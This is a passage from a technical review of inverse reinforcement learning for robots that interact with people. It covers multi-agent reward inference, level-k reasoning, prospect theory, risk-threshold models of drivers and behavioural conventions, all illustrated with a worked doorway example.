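$$\sum_i \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[\log D_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}[\log(1-D_i)] - \alpha_i\, \mathbb{E}\,\lvert \tilde R_i \rvert \Big)$$

The algorithm alternates between updating the rewards and improving each policy under its new reward. A high $R_i$ for demonstrated actions raises the first term, and a low $R_i$ for the policy's own actions raises the second.

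Chen and colleagues first used demonstrations from trained policies so they could compare the learned rewards with the true ones. One simulation had 20 strategies for balancing a pendulum, such as leaning it slightly left or right. The shared reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true task reward. A single reward fitted to all the demonstrations had a correlation of 0.51, because it mixed the goal with some of the strategies. For a simulated one-legged robot that could hop or crawl, the correlations were 0.94 for the shared reward and 0.89 for the single reward. The pendulum's strategy rewards were less accurate than its shared reward, with an average correlation of 0.78, but more accurate than rewards learned from each strategy separately, which averaged 0.64.

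Chen and colleagues then asked ten people to guide a robot arm by hand so that it returned table-tennis balls with a push, a slice or a topspin stroke. After half an hour of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls. Every participant demonstrated all three strokes and was told which one to play, and the researchers gave the method these labels. The personal part of the reward therefore described a stroke rather than a person. For demonstrations without labels, Chen and colleagues suggested adding a clustering method, such as the one by Nikolaidis and colleagues.

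A strategy also may not be something people want. Chen and colleagues attribute different strategies partly to mental shortcuts people use when the best solution is too hard to work out. Their formula represents these shortcuts as preferences. This does no harm if the robot only has to copy a topspin stroke, but the difference could matter if the task gets easier, because people might then stop using a shortcut, which they would have no reason to do with a preference.

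### A spread of driving styles

Drivers may not fall into a few types. In *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) assumed that the reward weights behind each recorded drive come from a probability distribution, which they tried to learn. They also criticised the clustering by Nikolaidis and colleagues, which groups people by their sequences of actions but learns rewards from other features, so two people in the same group might have different rewards. Sun and colleagues instead grouped drives by the features that appear in the reward.

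The method has two versions. One fits a mixture of Gaussian clusters to the features and runs IRL once for each cluster, which in practice again gives a few types of driver. The other learns a separate set of weights from every recorded drive. For a new driver, it finds the $k$ recorded drives with the most similar features and averages their weights, counting closer matches more. In both versions, the robot predicts the driver's path by assuming she will do the best she can under the chosen weights.

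Sun and colleagues tested the method on 270 real drives through one German and one American roundabout, learning from 210 and predicting the other 60. They used three features: how far the driver's speed was from a comfortable speed for the bend, how hard the driver accelerated or braked, and how abruptly the acceleration changed. A single reward for everyone gave an average error of 9.9 metres. Three clusters reduced the error to 8.7 metres, and averaging the 19 nearest drives reduced it to 6.5 metres.

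The best number of drives to average depended on the data. On clean simulated data, using only the nearest drive worked best, and the error grew with each additional drive. Real recordings were noisy and sparse, so averaging more drives helped.

Sun and colleagues picked drives with little interaction between cars, and none of their features involves another car. The styles they found are therefore ways of driving through a nearly empty roundabout. Each style is assigned to a drive rather than a driver, so someone running late on Monday and early on Tuesday would be counted under two styles.

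### When the partner reacts

Single-agent IRL can still work with a partner present if the partner follows a known, fixed policy. Researchers can then treat the partner's choices as another source of chance in the environment, like an icy road. The method goes wrong if they assume the wrong policy, and its predictions go wrong if the partner's policy later changes.

A common shortcut in research on self-driving cars was to replay the other driver's recorded path as if it were fixed. Suppose a driver pulls out in front of another car, which brakes to let her in. A method that holds the other car's path fixed assumes the gap would have opened anyway, so her move looks safe even though she was relying on the other driver to brake.

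Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2020), in *Diversity in Action*, measured how much this shortcut distorts the inferred rewards. They simulated two agents walking towards a goal, each with penalties for distance from the goal, for large steps, and for failing to mirror the other's movements. The agents had different weights. From 2,000 simulated walks, a single-agent method that treated the other agent as a moving obstacle gave these estimates:

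| Penalty | First agent, true | First agent, estimated | Second agent, true | Second agent, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the goal | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Large steps | 1.50 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Failing to mirror the other | 2.50 | 1.95 | 3.00 | 2.05 |

All the estimates are too low, but by different factors, so they distort the agents' priorities. If the factor were the same for all of them, the agents would only seem less reliable, as if they had a lower $\beta$. The first agent's penalty for failing to mirror is 6.25 times its penalty for distance, but about 7.9 times in the estimates. A robot using them would overestimate by about a quarter how much this agent cares about moving with its companion, compared with reaching the goal.

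Muench and colleagues proposed a method that gives each agent its own reward and lets the agents react to each other, called general-sum continuous inverse optimal control. "General-sum" means that the agents' rewards can have any relation to each other, from identical to opposed. The method looks for the reward weights $\theta$ that make both agents' recorded actions most probable:

$$\max_\theta \sum_t \Big( \ln \pi_{i,\theta}(u_{i,t} \mid x_{t-1}) + \ln \pi_{j,\theta}(u_{j,t} \mid x_{t-1}) \Big)$$

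where $x_{t-1}$ is the joint state just before time $t$ and $u$ is an action. Both agents see the joint state and know each other's policy, but neither knows what the other is about to do. Each follows a Boltzmann policy, averaging over the other's possible actions.

The method computes the policies backwards from the last time step. Near the recorded path, it approximates each reward by a quadratic function and the motion by a linear one, which makes each agent's policy a bell curve over actions. The centre of each curve depends on the centre of the other, so the method solves for both together, calculates how good each state is for each agent, and moves back one step. It can then calculate how a small change in the weights would affect the probability of the recorded actions, without training new policies by reinforcement learning for each change.

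The method recovered all six weights in the table correctly. But Muench and colleagues generated the walks with the same model they used to analyse them, so this confirms that the calculation works without showing that people behave as the model assumes.

In another test, they generated walks by two agents under a single controller, a common simplification in earlier research, and analysed them as if the agents had acted independently. The estimated weights were only about half the true ones. Under joint control, one agent can compensate when the other strays, so both vary their movements more. In a model of independent agents, the only explanation for this extra variation is that they care less about the outcome, which lowers the estimated weights.

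They also simulated a car and a pedestrian at a zebra crossing. A pedestrian who valued the car's progress as well as her own hurried at the start to clear the way. They left real traffic data to future work.

### Partners who see different things

Muench and colleagues assumed that both agents see everything that matters. When people sort onions on a conveyor belt, however, each worker can inspect an onion in her own hand but has to guess what the person opposite has found. *Dec-AIRL* (Sengadu Suresh, Gui and Doshi, 2023) gave each agent a policy that depends only on what that agent can observe.

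Their objective is adversarial, like the one Chen and colleagues used, but with one reward for the whole team. During training, a network that estimates future reward receives the complete state, including both workers' judgements of their onions. Each policy receives only its own worker's side of the state, so the robot can use its policy after training without access to what the human knows.

In the demonstrations, four pairs of people each sorted ten batches of ten onions. Sengadu Suresh and colleagues compared their method with MA-AIRL, an earlier adversarial method with a separate reward for each agent, and Co-GAIL, which imitates without learning a reward. Both of these assume that every agent knows the complete state. The researchers counted how often two workers would reach for or put down an onion at the same moment. Over 2,304 states, this happened 27 times with their method, 96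 times with MA-AIRL and 153 times with Co-GAIL.

They then had a robot arm sort onions with members of their laboratory in five sessions of ten onions. On average, the team left one blemished onion on the belt with the new method and two with MA-AIRL. A pair of people left none. The difference between the methods and the trial itself were both small, and the human sorters followed a fixed routine.

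In a simulated feeding task, the trained policies that supplied the demonstrations took an average of 24.5 steps to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. The new method took 35 steps, MA-AIRL 131 and Co-GAIL 165. Sengadu Suresh and colleagues added an error to the patient's observed position, which hurt MA-AIRL and Co-GAIL because they depended on it. The result shows the value of not relying on information that the robot lacks, but it gives little evidence about whether the recovered reward was right.

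The method uses one reward per team, so it can't represent a careful sorter and a hasty one as wanting different things. Sengadu Suresh and colleagues suggested making the reward depend on the partner's type, much as Nikolaidis and colleagues had done, but left this to future work.

### Averaging over the other agents

Later work returned to separate rewards and replaced adversarial training with a more direct calculation. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, start from the value of an action to agent $i$, averaged over what the others are likely to do:

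$$\bar Q_i(s,a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}}\big[ Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}) \big]$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. The value of going at the doorway, $-p(c + Lc_R)$, is an average of this kind, since it already allows for the chance that the robot waits. Each agent then follows a Boltzmann policy based on $\bar Q_i$.

While the other agents' policies stay fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem. Haynam and colleagues can therefore use IQ-Learn, a single-agent method that searches for values and derives the reward from them:

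$$\bar R_i(s,a_i) = \bar Q_i(s,a_i) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V_i(s')]$$

Here $V_i(s')$ is the value of the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The reward for an action is its total value minus what the agent expects to gain afterwards. Training raises the rewards of demonstrated actions and keeps low the values of states that the learned policies reach. All the policies then change a little, and the process repeats.

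The method assumes that each agent knows how the others tend to behave, but not what they will do next. The researchers need to see every agent's actions and to be able to run the task, because the method keeps collecting new interactions as it learns.

Haynam and colleagues tested the new method on three simulated tasks. In one, two agents collected gems, some of which they could pick up only together. The others were an Overcooked kitchen and a crossing with four cars. They compared it with behaviour cloning, MA-AIRL and two versions of IQ-Learn, one of which treats each agent separately. The new method often did more than two to five times better than earlier multi-agent methods in average reward, data efficiency and reward recovery.

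The demonstrators in all three tasks were trained agents that were fairly similar to each other. Every car at the crossing received 2 points for reaching its destination and lost 4 for a collision, and both cooks received the same reward for a soup. The tests show that the method can recover rewards when agents interact, but not that it can tell a cautious driver from an aggressive one or separate a driver's concern for others from her own interests. Villin and Dimitrakakis try to separate those two motives by Bayesian inference of altruism levels.

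Different full rewards can also have the same average over the robot's actions. Suppose a selfish person with $d = 2$ and $c = 10$ is at the doorway with a robot that goes 10% of the time. Going gives her −1 on average. Her reward for going could be 0 when the robot waits and −10 when it goes, or it could be −1 in both cases, which would describe someone who slightly dislikes going and doesn't mind collisions. With either reward she goes 73% of the time. If the robot starts going half the time, she goes 5% of the time with the first reward and still 73% with the second. Haynam and colleagues fit a full reward that agrees with the averages and use a further term to choose among the candidates, but the demonstrations at this one doorway don't determine which candidate is right.

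### Learning during the interaction

The methods so far learn about people who are interacting with someone other than the robot. But a robot at a crossing is one of the agents, and the people it observes are reacting to it. Earlier research on learning by interacting required the robot's reward to be either the same as the human's or its exact opposite. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows any combination of rewards.

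The robot knows its own reward $r_l$ and has to find out the human's. The method has two linked objectives. The lower one looks for the human reward parameters $\theta_e$ that best explain the interactions so far:

$$\theta_e^*(\theta_l) = \arg\min_{\theta_e} \Big( -\sum \ln \pi_{\theta_l,\theta_e}(a \mid s) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta_e \rVert^2 \Big)$$

where $\pi_{\theta_l,\theta_e}$ is the pair of policies that follows from the two sets of parameters, and the last term discourages large weights. The upper objective chooses the robot's parameters $\theta_l$ so that this pair of policies earns as much of the robot's true reward as possible.

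It may seem odd for the robot to learn parameters for a reward that it already knows. Mao and colleagues do this so that the robot's policy and its model of the human's policy always belong to the same game. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Compute both policies from the current parameters.
2. Let the robot follow its own policy with the human, and record what happens.
3. Adjust $\theta_e$ by the difference between the recorded feature counts and the predicted ones. Apart from the penalty on large weights, this is the update that Ziebart and colleagues used.
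4. Adjust $\theta_l$, allowing for the fact that a change in the robot's behaviour will also change what it infers about the human.

Calculating the last step exactly would be slow, so Mao and colleagues shift all the parameters at once in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and compare the results. They prove that the average squared slope of the upper objective shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ rounds. This means that the method converges, but not necessarily to the human's true reward.

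The method assumes that both agents see the complete state, that the human acts on a fixed reward, and that each pair of rewards leads to one predictable pair of policies. Other methods relax some of these assumptions and also estimate how deeply a person reasons about her partner.

Mao and colleagues tested it on four tasks, including a simulated crosswalk. In the crosswalk task, a robot and a human, each represented by a moving point, cross paths on the way to different goals and lose reward if they collide. The human is a simulated agent with an assigned reward. The scores below are average total rewards, so scores closer to zero are better.

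| Method | Robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with both true rewards | −20.2 | −13.0 |
| Multi-agent IRL with demonstrations based on both true rewards | −20.6 | −13.5 |
| Bi-level method | −21.1 | −13.2 |
| Interactive method that assumes a shared reward | −54.2 | −38.1 |
| IRL from demonstrations recorded with the untrained robot | −101.5 | −41.4 |

The bi-level method came within about 4% of the score the robot could achieve if it knew both rewards. The worst method learned from a human reacting to an untrained robot and never updated its data as the robot changed. The method that assumed a shared reward also did badly here, although it worked as well as the bi-level method in a StarCraft task where the agents did share one.

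Mao and colleagues produced these scores by computing both agents' policies from the learned rewards after each round and scoring them with the true rewards. The simulated human therefore acted on the reward that the robot had inferred for it, not on its own, which can inflate the scores. In another task, a game of deception, the worst method's team scored 13.1, well above the 5.0 it could get with the true rewards, presumably because the opponent was acting on a badly inferred reward. A stricter test would pair the trained robot with the original simulated human.

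Collisions at the crosswalk also increased before they decreased. With random initial rewards, the agents wandered and seldom met. As the inferred rewards improved, both headed straight for their goals and collided more often, until the robot learned to give way. The robot needed about 100 rounds before it reliably reached its goal with few collisions.

A real pedestrian may cross in front of a robot only once. The robots built by Nikolaidis and colleagues could adapt to a new partner after a few movements because they had already learned a reward for each type of partner from other people. The methods of 2025 and 2026 handle interaction better, but they learn each agent's reward from scratch and cannot apply what they learned about one person to the next.

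## The view that people reason differently

The hurried selfish person at the doorway goes 12% of the time if she is certain that the robot will go, and 98% of the time if she is certain that it will wait ($p = 0$, $D = 4$). Her reward function is the same in both cases ($d = 4$, $c = 6$, $L = 0$, with $\beta = 1$), so the gap of 86 percentage points comes entirely from what she expects the robot to do. It is wider than the 61-point gap between hurried and unhurried people.

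On this view, most people around a robot want much the same thing, to get where they are going without being hurt, but they differ in how they reason from that goal to an action. This matters to robot designers because information can change what people do. If the robot lights a sign saying that it will wait, and people believe it, the person who was certain that the robot would go now goes 98% of the time, up from 12%. The unhurried selfish person also went 12% of the time, but because she hardly minded waiting, and the sign raises her rate only to 73%.

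### How far people think about each other

It is easier to predict what someone will do at a doorway if you know what she expects you to do, which depends on what she thinks you expect of her, and so on. Level-k models stop this regress after a fixed number of steps. A level-0 person doesn't think about the other person's decisions at all. A level-1 person assumes everyone else is level 0 and responds to that, a level-2 person assumes everyone else is level 1, and so on.

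Let two hurried selfish people meet at the doorway, each with $d = 4$ and $c = 6$, and let a level-0 person treat the other as a stationary object that will never enter the door. The Boltzmann formula then gives:

| Level | Expects the other to go | Goes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 98% |
| 1 | 98% | 13% |
| 2 | 13% | 96% |
| 3 | 96% | 15% |

These people have identical rewards, yet whether they push through or hold back alternates from one level to the next. A level-1 person and a level-2 person usually pass without trouble, but two level-2 people collide 92% of the time, and two level-1 people both wait 76% of the time. In the equilibrium where both people behave alike and correctly predict how often the other goes, each goes 60% of the time, a rate that matches no one in the table.

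Most multi-agent IRL assumes an equilibrium. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, instead inferred drivers' levels and reward weights together:

1. Start with a guess at the reward weights.
2. Compute the policy of every level for both drivers, from level 0 upwards.
3. Go through each recorded interaction and use Bayes' rule to update the probability that each driver is at each level.
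4. Adjust the weights so that the recorded actions become more probable, averaging over the levels, and repeat from step 2.

In the doorway example, if levels 0 to 2 are equally likely at first, seeing someone wait once raises the probability that she is level 1 from 33% to 94%. One observation is this informative only because we already know her reward. In real traffic, the method has to estimate both the reward and the level.

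Tian and colleagues used real recordings of a forced merge, in which one driver's lane runs out. They learned reward weights for progress, comfort and safety from 30 interactions and tested the model on another 15. The merging drivers all shared one set of weights, and the drivers in the other lane shared another. In the model, merging drivers could therefore differ only in their reasoning level and random noise.

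In simulations of the test interactions using the learned rewards, the drivers made the same choice as the real ones about whether to yield 93% of the time. A method that modeled every driver as level 1 matched 73% of the time, and one that fixed in advance who leads and who follows matched 60%. With 15 test interactions, the 20-point lead over the level-1 method is a difference of about three interactions, so the result is encouraging but slight. The level-1 method also produced the deadlock in the table, where both drivers yield at first.

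The choice of reasoning model also changed what the drivers seemed to want. When the method allowed drivers to have different reasoning levels, those in the through lane appeared to care mostly about progress and comfort, which fits the idea that people with the right of way leave safety to others. When the method assumed everyone was level 1, drivers in both lanes appeared to care mostly about safety and comfort.

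Tian and colleagues kept each driver's level fixed throughout an interaction. But they noticed that some real drivers seemed to compete for dominance in the first moments of a merge, which a fixed level can't capture.

### Distorted weighing of risk

A person can predict her partner well and still misjudge the gamble she faces. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, describes two such distortions. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, built both into a robot's model of its partner. The first distortion changes how large a reward $R$ feels:

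$$v(R) = \begin{cases} R^{a} & R \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-R)^{b} & R < 0 \end{cases}$$

With $a$ and $b$ below 1, each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. With $\lambda$ above 1, losses matter more than gains. The second distortion changes how likely an outcome feels:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

When $\gamma$ is below 1, small probabilities feel larger than they are and large ones feel smaller. Kwon and colleagues rescale the distorted probabilities to add up to one, then put the distorted values into the Boltzmann formula.

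Suppose the unhurried selfish person ($d = 1$, $c = 6$) meets a robot that goes 5% of the time. Without distortion, $D = 1 - 0.05 \times 6 = 0.7$ and she goes 67% of the time. If $\gamma = 0.5$ for both gains and losses and the rewards are unchanged, the 5% chance feels like 19%, so $D$ is about −0.12 and she goes 47% of the time. Loss aversion could not be distinguished from a higher $\beta$ here, because every outcome at the doorway is zero or a loss, and a higher $\lambda$ would multiply them all just as a higher $\beta$ would.

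Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people online to imagine driving a rental car back as a traffic light turned yellow. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, and stopping would make them late and incur a fine. When the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, accelerating had the higher expected reward, but most people still stopped. A Boltzmann model can't predict this, since it gives the better of two actions at least half the probability whatever $\beta$ is. The bias appeared when the two options had similar expected rewards, but when the difference was large, people chose the better one 93% of the time.

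In a second task, people and a robot arm stacked cups. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21. Most of 50 online participants preferred the stable tower, and ten people working with the real arm built it in 75% of trials. When the arm used the Boltzmann model, it predicted that people would build the unstable tower, so it reached for the wrong cup and got in their way. With the prospect-theory model, the teams finished faster and the arm travelled a shorter distance.

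The laboratory trial is better evidence than the prediction scores. Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to people's choices and then scored them on the same choices, which favours prospect theory because it has six adjustable numbers and the Boltzmann model has one. They also pooled everyone's answers, so they found a shared bias rather than differences between people.

Someone may also choose cautiously because she values the first 20 points more than the next 85, rather than because she weighs probabilities oddly. If she values points by their square root, the stable tower is worth 4.5 to her and the gamble 2.0, and an ordinary Boltzmann model predicts that she will play safe. Prospect theory's function $v$ makes a similar adjustment and arguably describes what people want, so only the theory's distortion of probabilities is clearly a claim about how they reason.

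In *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020) combined prospect theory with level-k reasoning. They simulated two agents leaving a room by different doors. Here a level-0 agent gives way to others, so when two level-1 agents met, each expected the other to yield and they collided. Level-2 agents expected a pushy partner and held back. A level-1 agent paired with a level-2 agent did best.

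Distorting the probabilities then had opposite effects on the two levels. A level-1 agent is nearly sure that its partner will yield. The distortion lowers that probability, which makes the agent more careful, and pairs of level-1 agents succeeded more often. A level-2 agent thinks its partner is unlikely to yield, so the distortion raises the probability and makes the agent bolder. Pairs of level-2 agents succeeded less often. The same bias can therefore make some people more cautious and others more reckless, depending on what they already expected.

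From 100 simulated runs, the inverse method identified one agent's level correctly 86% of the time and the other's 92%. The learned rewards had an average correlation of 0.88 with the true ones, compared with 0.54 for a method that ignored both levels and risk. The simulated agents followed the model exactly, so this test only checks the calculation.

The two studies by Tian, Sun and Tomizuka also reveal a weakness of level-k models. A level-1 agent is pushy in the simulated room, where level 0 gives way, but cautious at the doorway, where level 0 ignores the other person. "Level 1" therefore has no definite meaning until a researcher decides what level 0 does, and that decision can reverse the model's predictions about agents at every other level.

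### Beliefs about the partner's goals

Level-k models assume that everyone knows what the others want, and limit only how many steps people reason about each other. But people meeting a robot for the first time may not know what it is trying to do, and what they learn about this can change their behaviour.

The hurried selfish person might think that the robot is either timid and goes 8% of the time, or pushy and goes 78% of the time. If both seem equally likely, she expects it to go 43% of the time, and she goes 81% of the time herself. After she sees it wait once, she thinks there is an 81% chance that it is timid. She now expects it to go 22% of the time, and she goes 94% of the time. Someone who has met the robot twenty times can therefore behave very differently from a newcomer who wants the same things.

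*Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) added such beliefs to reward inference. Its method, MIRL-ToM, first works out what each teammate could have believed about the other at every step. It starts from a list of possible reward functions, called profiles, and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule as the other teammate acts. It then runs maximum entropy IRL on each teammate separately, simulating the other according to that teammate's beliefs at the time.

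Wu and colleagues tested the method on 16 recorded runs of a simulated search and rescue, each 25 steps long. A medic and an explorer had to be in the same place to evacuate a victim. When the method assumed that each agent believed its partner wanted the opposite of what the partner really wanted, the reward weights never converged. An agent that expects its partner to avoid victims has no sensible reason to wait beside one, so no stable set of weights could explain what the agents did. When the assumed beliefs changed over the run, the method reproduced the behaviour well, even if the true profile was missing from the list of profiles.

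The method was less successful at recovering the rewards. The explorer's true weights were 0.50 for evacuating victims and 0.25 for staying near a medic who calls for help. In one test the learned weights were 0.17 and 0.62, which reverses the explorer's priorities. But an explorer with these weights matched the demonstrations as closely as a fresh run with the true weights did. Wu and colleagues used only synthetic agents, because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the learned weights against it, and they named human data as the next step.

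### Acting only when the risk is too high

In the models so far, people look for the best action, even if their reasoning is shallow or their beliefs are mistaken. They may instead settle for an action that is safe enough. *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions* (2023) proposes that each driver has a plan and a belief about what the other driver will do. The driver perceives a level of risk based on both, and acts to keep it below a personal threshold.

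In *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024) built a full model on this idea and compared it with a driving experiment. In that experiment, described in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023), nine pairs of people controlled the speed of two cars on merging roads. Every trial began with the cars on a collision course. The drivers were told to keep their initial speed but prevent a collision, and neither had the right of way. Each pair drove 110 trials, 990 in all.

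The drivers all had the same instructions, and so similar goals, but they still drove differently in many ways. In the third pair, the driver on the left did nearly all the work of avoiding a collision, mostly by braking, while the driver on the right hardly reacted. Other pairs shared the work about equally.

Each simulated driver plans a constant acceleration $a_t$ that minimises

$$J = \sum_t \left( (v_t - v_d)^2 + a_t^2 \right)$$

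where $v_t$ is the driver's speed and $v_d$ the speed she wants. The sum penalises the wrong speed and hard acceleration, and has no term for collisions. Safety comes in through these steps:

1. The driver watches the other car's position, speed and acceleration, and forms a belief about where it will be over the next six seconds. Erratic driving makes the belief less certain.
2. She compares the belief with her own plan. The probability that the two cars will overlap is her perceived risk.
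3. If the risk rises above her upper threshold, she makes a new plan that brings it well down. Otherwise she keeps the old plan.
4. If the risk stays below a lower threshold for 1.6 seconds, she returns to her normal speed.

Both thresholds also shift with the cars' relative position and speed, because the driver behind is usually more responsible for avoiding a crash. In the third pair, the left driver's upper threshold was 0.49 before this adjustment and the right driver's was 0.63. The left driver therefore acts first, which lowers the risk for both, so the right driver never has to act.

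The simulated drivers left an average gap of 4.8 metres and collided in 29 of 990 trials, compared with 4.5 metres and 28 collisions for the human drivers. Like the human drivers, they held one acceleration for a while and then changed it abruptly. The model predicts this because its drivers change their plans only when the risk crosses a threshold.

Siebinga and colleagues estimated the thresholds from how each person responded in the first second of control, so the later gaps and the order of merging provide a partial test of the model. But they set ten other parameters by hand, some of them to match the same recordings. The simulated drivers also occasionally braked to a standstill, which the people never did.

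A low risk threshold can produce much the same behaviour as a strong dislike of collisions, but the behaviour differs when the severity of a collision changes. Perceived risk in this model is only the probability of a collision, regardless of its severity. If engineers pad the robot so that nobody gets hurt, a person who maximises reward becomes bolder, while a person with a fixed threshold behaves as before. The merging experiment can't show which happens, because every collision had the same penalty, a 20-second pause.

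### Several mechanisms in one pedestrian

Reasoning also takes time. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula (2022) modelled drivers turning left across oncoming traffic as gathering noisy evidence until they have enough to decide. Drivers were more likely to turn when the gap was larger. They took longer to respond when the oncoming car was further away in time, but not when it was further away in distance. A reward function and a Boltzmann formula give the probability of each choice, but not how long the driver takes to decide.

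Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road*, asked how much of this machinery a model needs. They started from five things that drivers and pedestrians are known to do, and added mechanisms to a simple model until it did all five:

- A model that looked only half a second ahead was enough for two of them. Its pedestrians slowed down before crossing in front of a yielding car, and stepped out before the car had fully stopped.
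- Drivers also brake harder than necessary to show that they will wait, and speed up to show that they won't. The model did this only when its drivers looked further ahead and considered how their own movements would change what the pedestrian did.
- Pedestrians hesitate even when they have time to cross in front of a car that isn't yielding. Noise in what they see explained this. They misjudge the car's arrival in both directions equally, but thinking that there is time when there isn't could be fatal, so uncertainty makes them slow down.

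In a virtual-reality experiment, 60 people chose when to cross in front of approaching cars. When the car braked for them, some crossed early and others waited until it had almost stopped. Only models that both filtered noisy perception and accumulated evidence reproduced the two groups. Markkula and colleagues then had 32 pairs of people meet as driver and pedestrian 1,280 times. Without being fitted to these meetings, their model predicted well how timing and the presence of a zebra crossing would affect who went first. These predictions show that reasoning shapes what people do on the road, but they are about people in general and explain less about why one pedestrian differs from another.

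### The reward function inside the reasoning model

Defenders of the reward view can point out that Markkula's simulated pedestrians still pursue rewards. They gain from making progress and lose from effort and discomfort, and simulated drivers are penalized for ignoring a pedestrian's priority. Real drivers also asserted their priority more strongly than the simulated ones, and Markkula and colleagues suggest that adding social value orientation to the model might remove this difference.

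One reply is that the other models also include rewards. The level-k method for merging estimates reward weights, the prospect-theory robot has to know its partner's rewards and the probabilities before it can distort them, and MIRL-ToM ends with ordinary IRL. Even Siebinga's drivers have a cost function that covers speed and comfort. If this reply is right, a theory of reasoning replaces the formula that turns rewards into actions, but a robot still has to infer the rewards.

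*Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving* gives this reply some empirical support. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023) used drone recordings of about 4,400 decisions to wait or proceed at an intersection, a roundabout and a pedestrian crossing. For each decision, they looked for weights on safety and progress that would make it the best choice. In their worked example, a driver waits to turn right while an oncoming car speeds up. Waiting scores 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for progress, and turning scores −0.9 for safety and 1 for progress. If the weights add up to 1, waiting is best whenever the weight on safety is at least 0.39.

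Estimating the weights on safety and progress from data, instead of setting them equal, improved predictions of new decisions under every game-theoretic model of reasoning tested. So a robot benefits from learning what drivers want, whichever of these models describes their reasoning.

Sarkar and colleagues also found weights that explained every decision, whether they assumed an equilibrium, an optimist who considers only the best case or a pessimist who considers only the worst. As with the hidden rewards in Overcooked, being able to fit every decision is no evidence for the reward view. They also tried a safety threshold, under which a driver considers progress only once an action is safe enough. Combined with the equilibrium assumption, this threshold explained 68% of decisions at the intersection, 97% at the roundabout and all of them at the crossing.

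The thresholds were more stable across speeds than the weights, differing significantly in 42% of comparisons rather than 72%. Thresholds gave better predictions at the pedestrian crossing, while weights did better in the other two places. Drivers may trade safety against progress around other cars but switch to a minimum standard around pedestrians.

A model can include a reward function and still attribute the differences between people to something else. Tian and colleagues gave all merging drivers the same reward weights but varied their reasoning levels, and Siebinga and colleagues gave all 18 drivers the same cost function but varied their thresholds. If these models are right, a robot that infers only rewards will wrongly attribute those differences to rewards, and behaviour alone can't in general show what causes them.

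The threshold model is also hard to express as a reward function. An ordinary reward function scores states and actions, so a collision that is twice as likely counts for twice as much. A driver with a threshold ignores a doubling of the risk from 10% to 20%, but brakes when it passes 50%. A reward function that described her would have to score her beliefs about the road as well as events on it.

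## The view that groups settle on different conventions

The first two views explain differences in behavior by what individuals want or how they reason. A third view is that groups settle on different conventions. In one office, people leaving a room go first and people entering wait. In another, people entering go first. The people in both offices may want the same things and reason equally well, but the difference persists because nobody gains by breaking the local convention while everyone else follows it.

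Such a habit is a convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in defining a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem with more than one workable solution.

### Two equilibria at the doorway

Suppose that the human and the robot each lose $d$ by waiting and $c$ in a collision, where $0 < d < c$, and that neither's reward depends on the other's losses. If the human goes and the robot waits, the human loses nothing and can't do better. The robot loses $d$, but it would lose $c$ if it went too. So "human first" is an equilibrium. By the same argument with the roles swapped, "robot first" is also an equilibrium. Two groups with the same rewards can therefore do opposite things.

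Rewards still determine whether a convention is possible. If $d$ is greater than $c$, going is better whatever the other does, so no habit of waiting could last. If the human cares about the robot, the condition for her to wait changes from $d < c$ to $d < c + L c_R$. If she is hostile enough for the robot's loss to cancel out her own, she has no reason to wait under any convention.

In a third equilibrium, each goes with probability $d/c$. With $d = 4$ and $c = 6$, each goes two thirds of the time, they collide 44% of the time, and each loses 4 units on average. Under a convention, the one who waits loses 4 units and the other loses nothing, so one of them is better off than in the third equilibrium and the other is no worse off.

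Real people make mistakes, so suppose that everyone in the two offices is hurried and selfish ($d = 4$, $c = 6$) and follows the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$. Three patterns are then stable in the sense that everyone's expectations are correct:

| Pattern | People leaving go | People entering go |
|---|---|---|
| Leavers first | 96% | 15% |
| Enterers first | 15% | 96% |
| No convention | 60% | 60% |

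The last pattern is fragile. If the people leaving happen to go 58% of the time, the people entering respond by going 63% of the time. The people leaving then drop to 56%, and so on until the office settles on "enterers first". A small accident in the other direction would have led to "leavers first".

People leaving the two offices differ by 81 percentage points in how often they go first, even though their rewards are the same. A convention can also hide a difference in rewards. If everyone in a third office is unhurried ($d = 1$), people on the side that goes first there do so 67% of the time. A hurried person from the side that waits goes first only 15% of the time, so an observer comparing the two would conclude that the unhurried person was in more of a hurry.

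Reasoning levels 2 and 3 also give figures of 96% and 15%, but a level-2 person may misjudge her partner, while people who share a convention judge each other correctly. They misjudge people when they visit a group with a different convention. If someone from the leavers-first office tries to leave a room in the other office, she and the person entering collide 92% of the time.

### Identical rewards, incompatible habits

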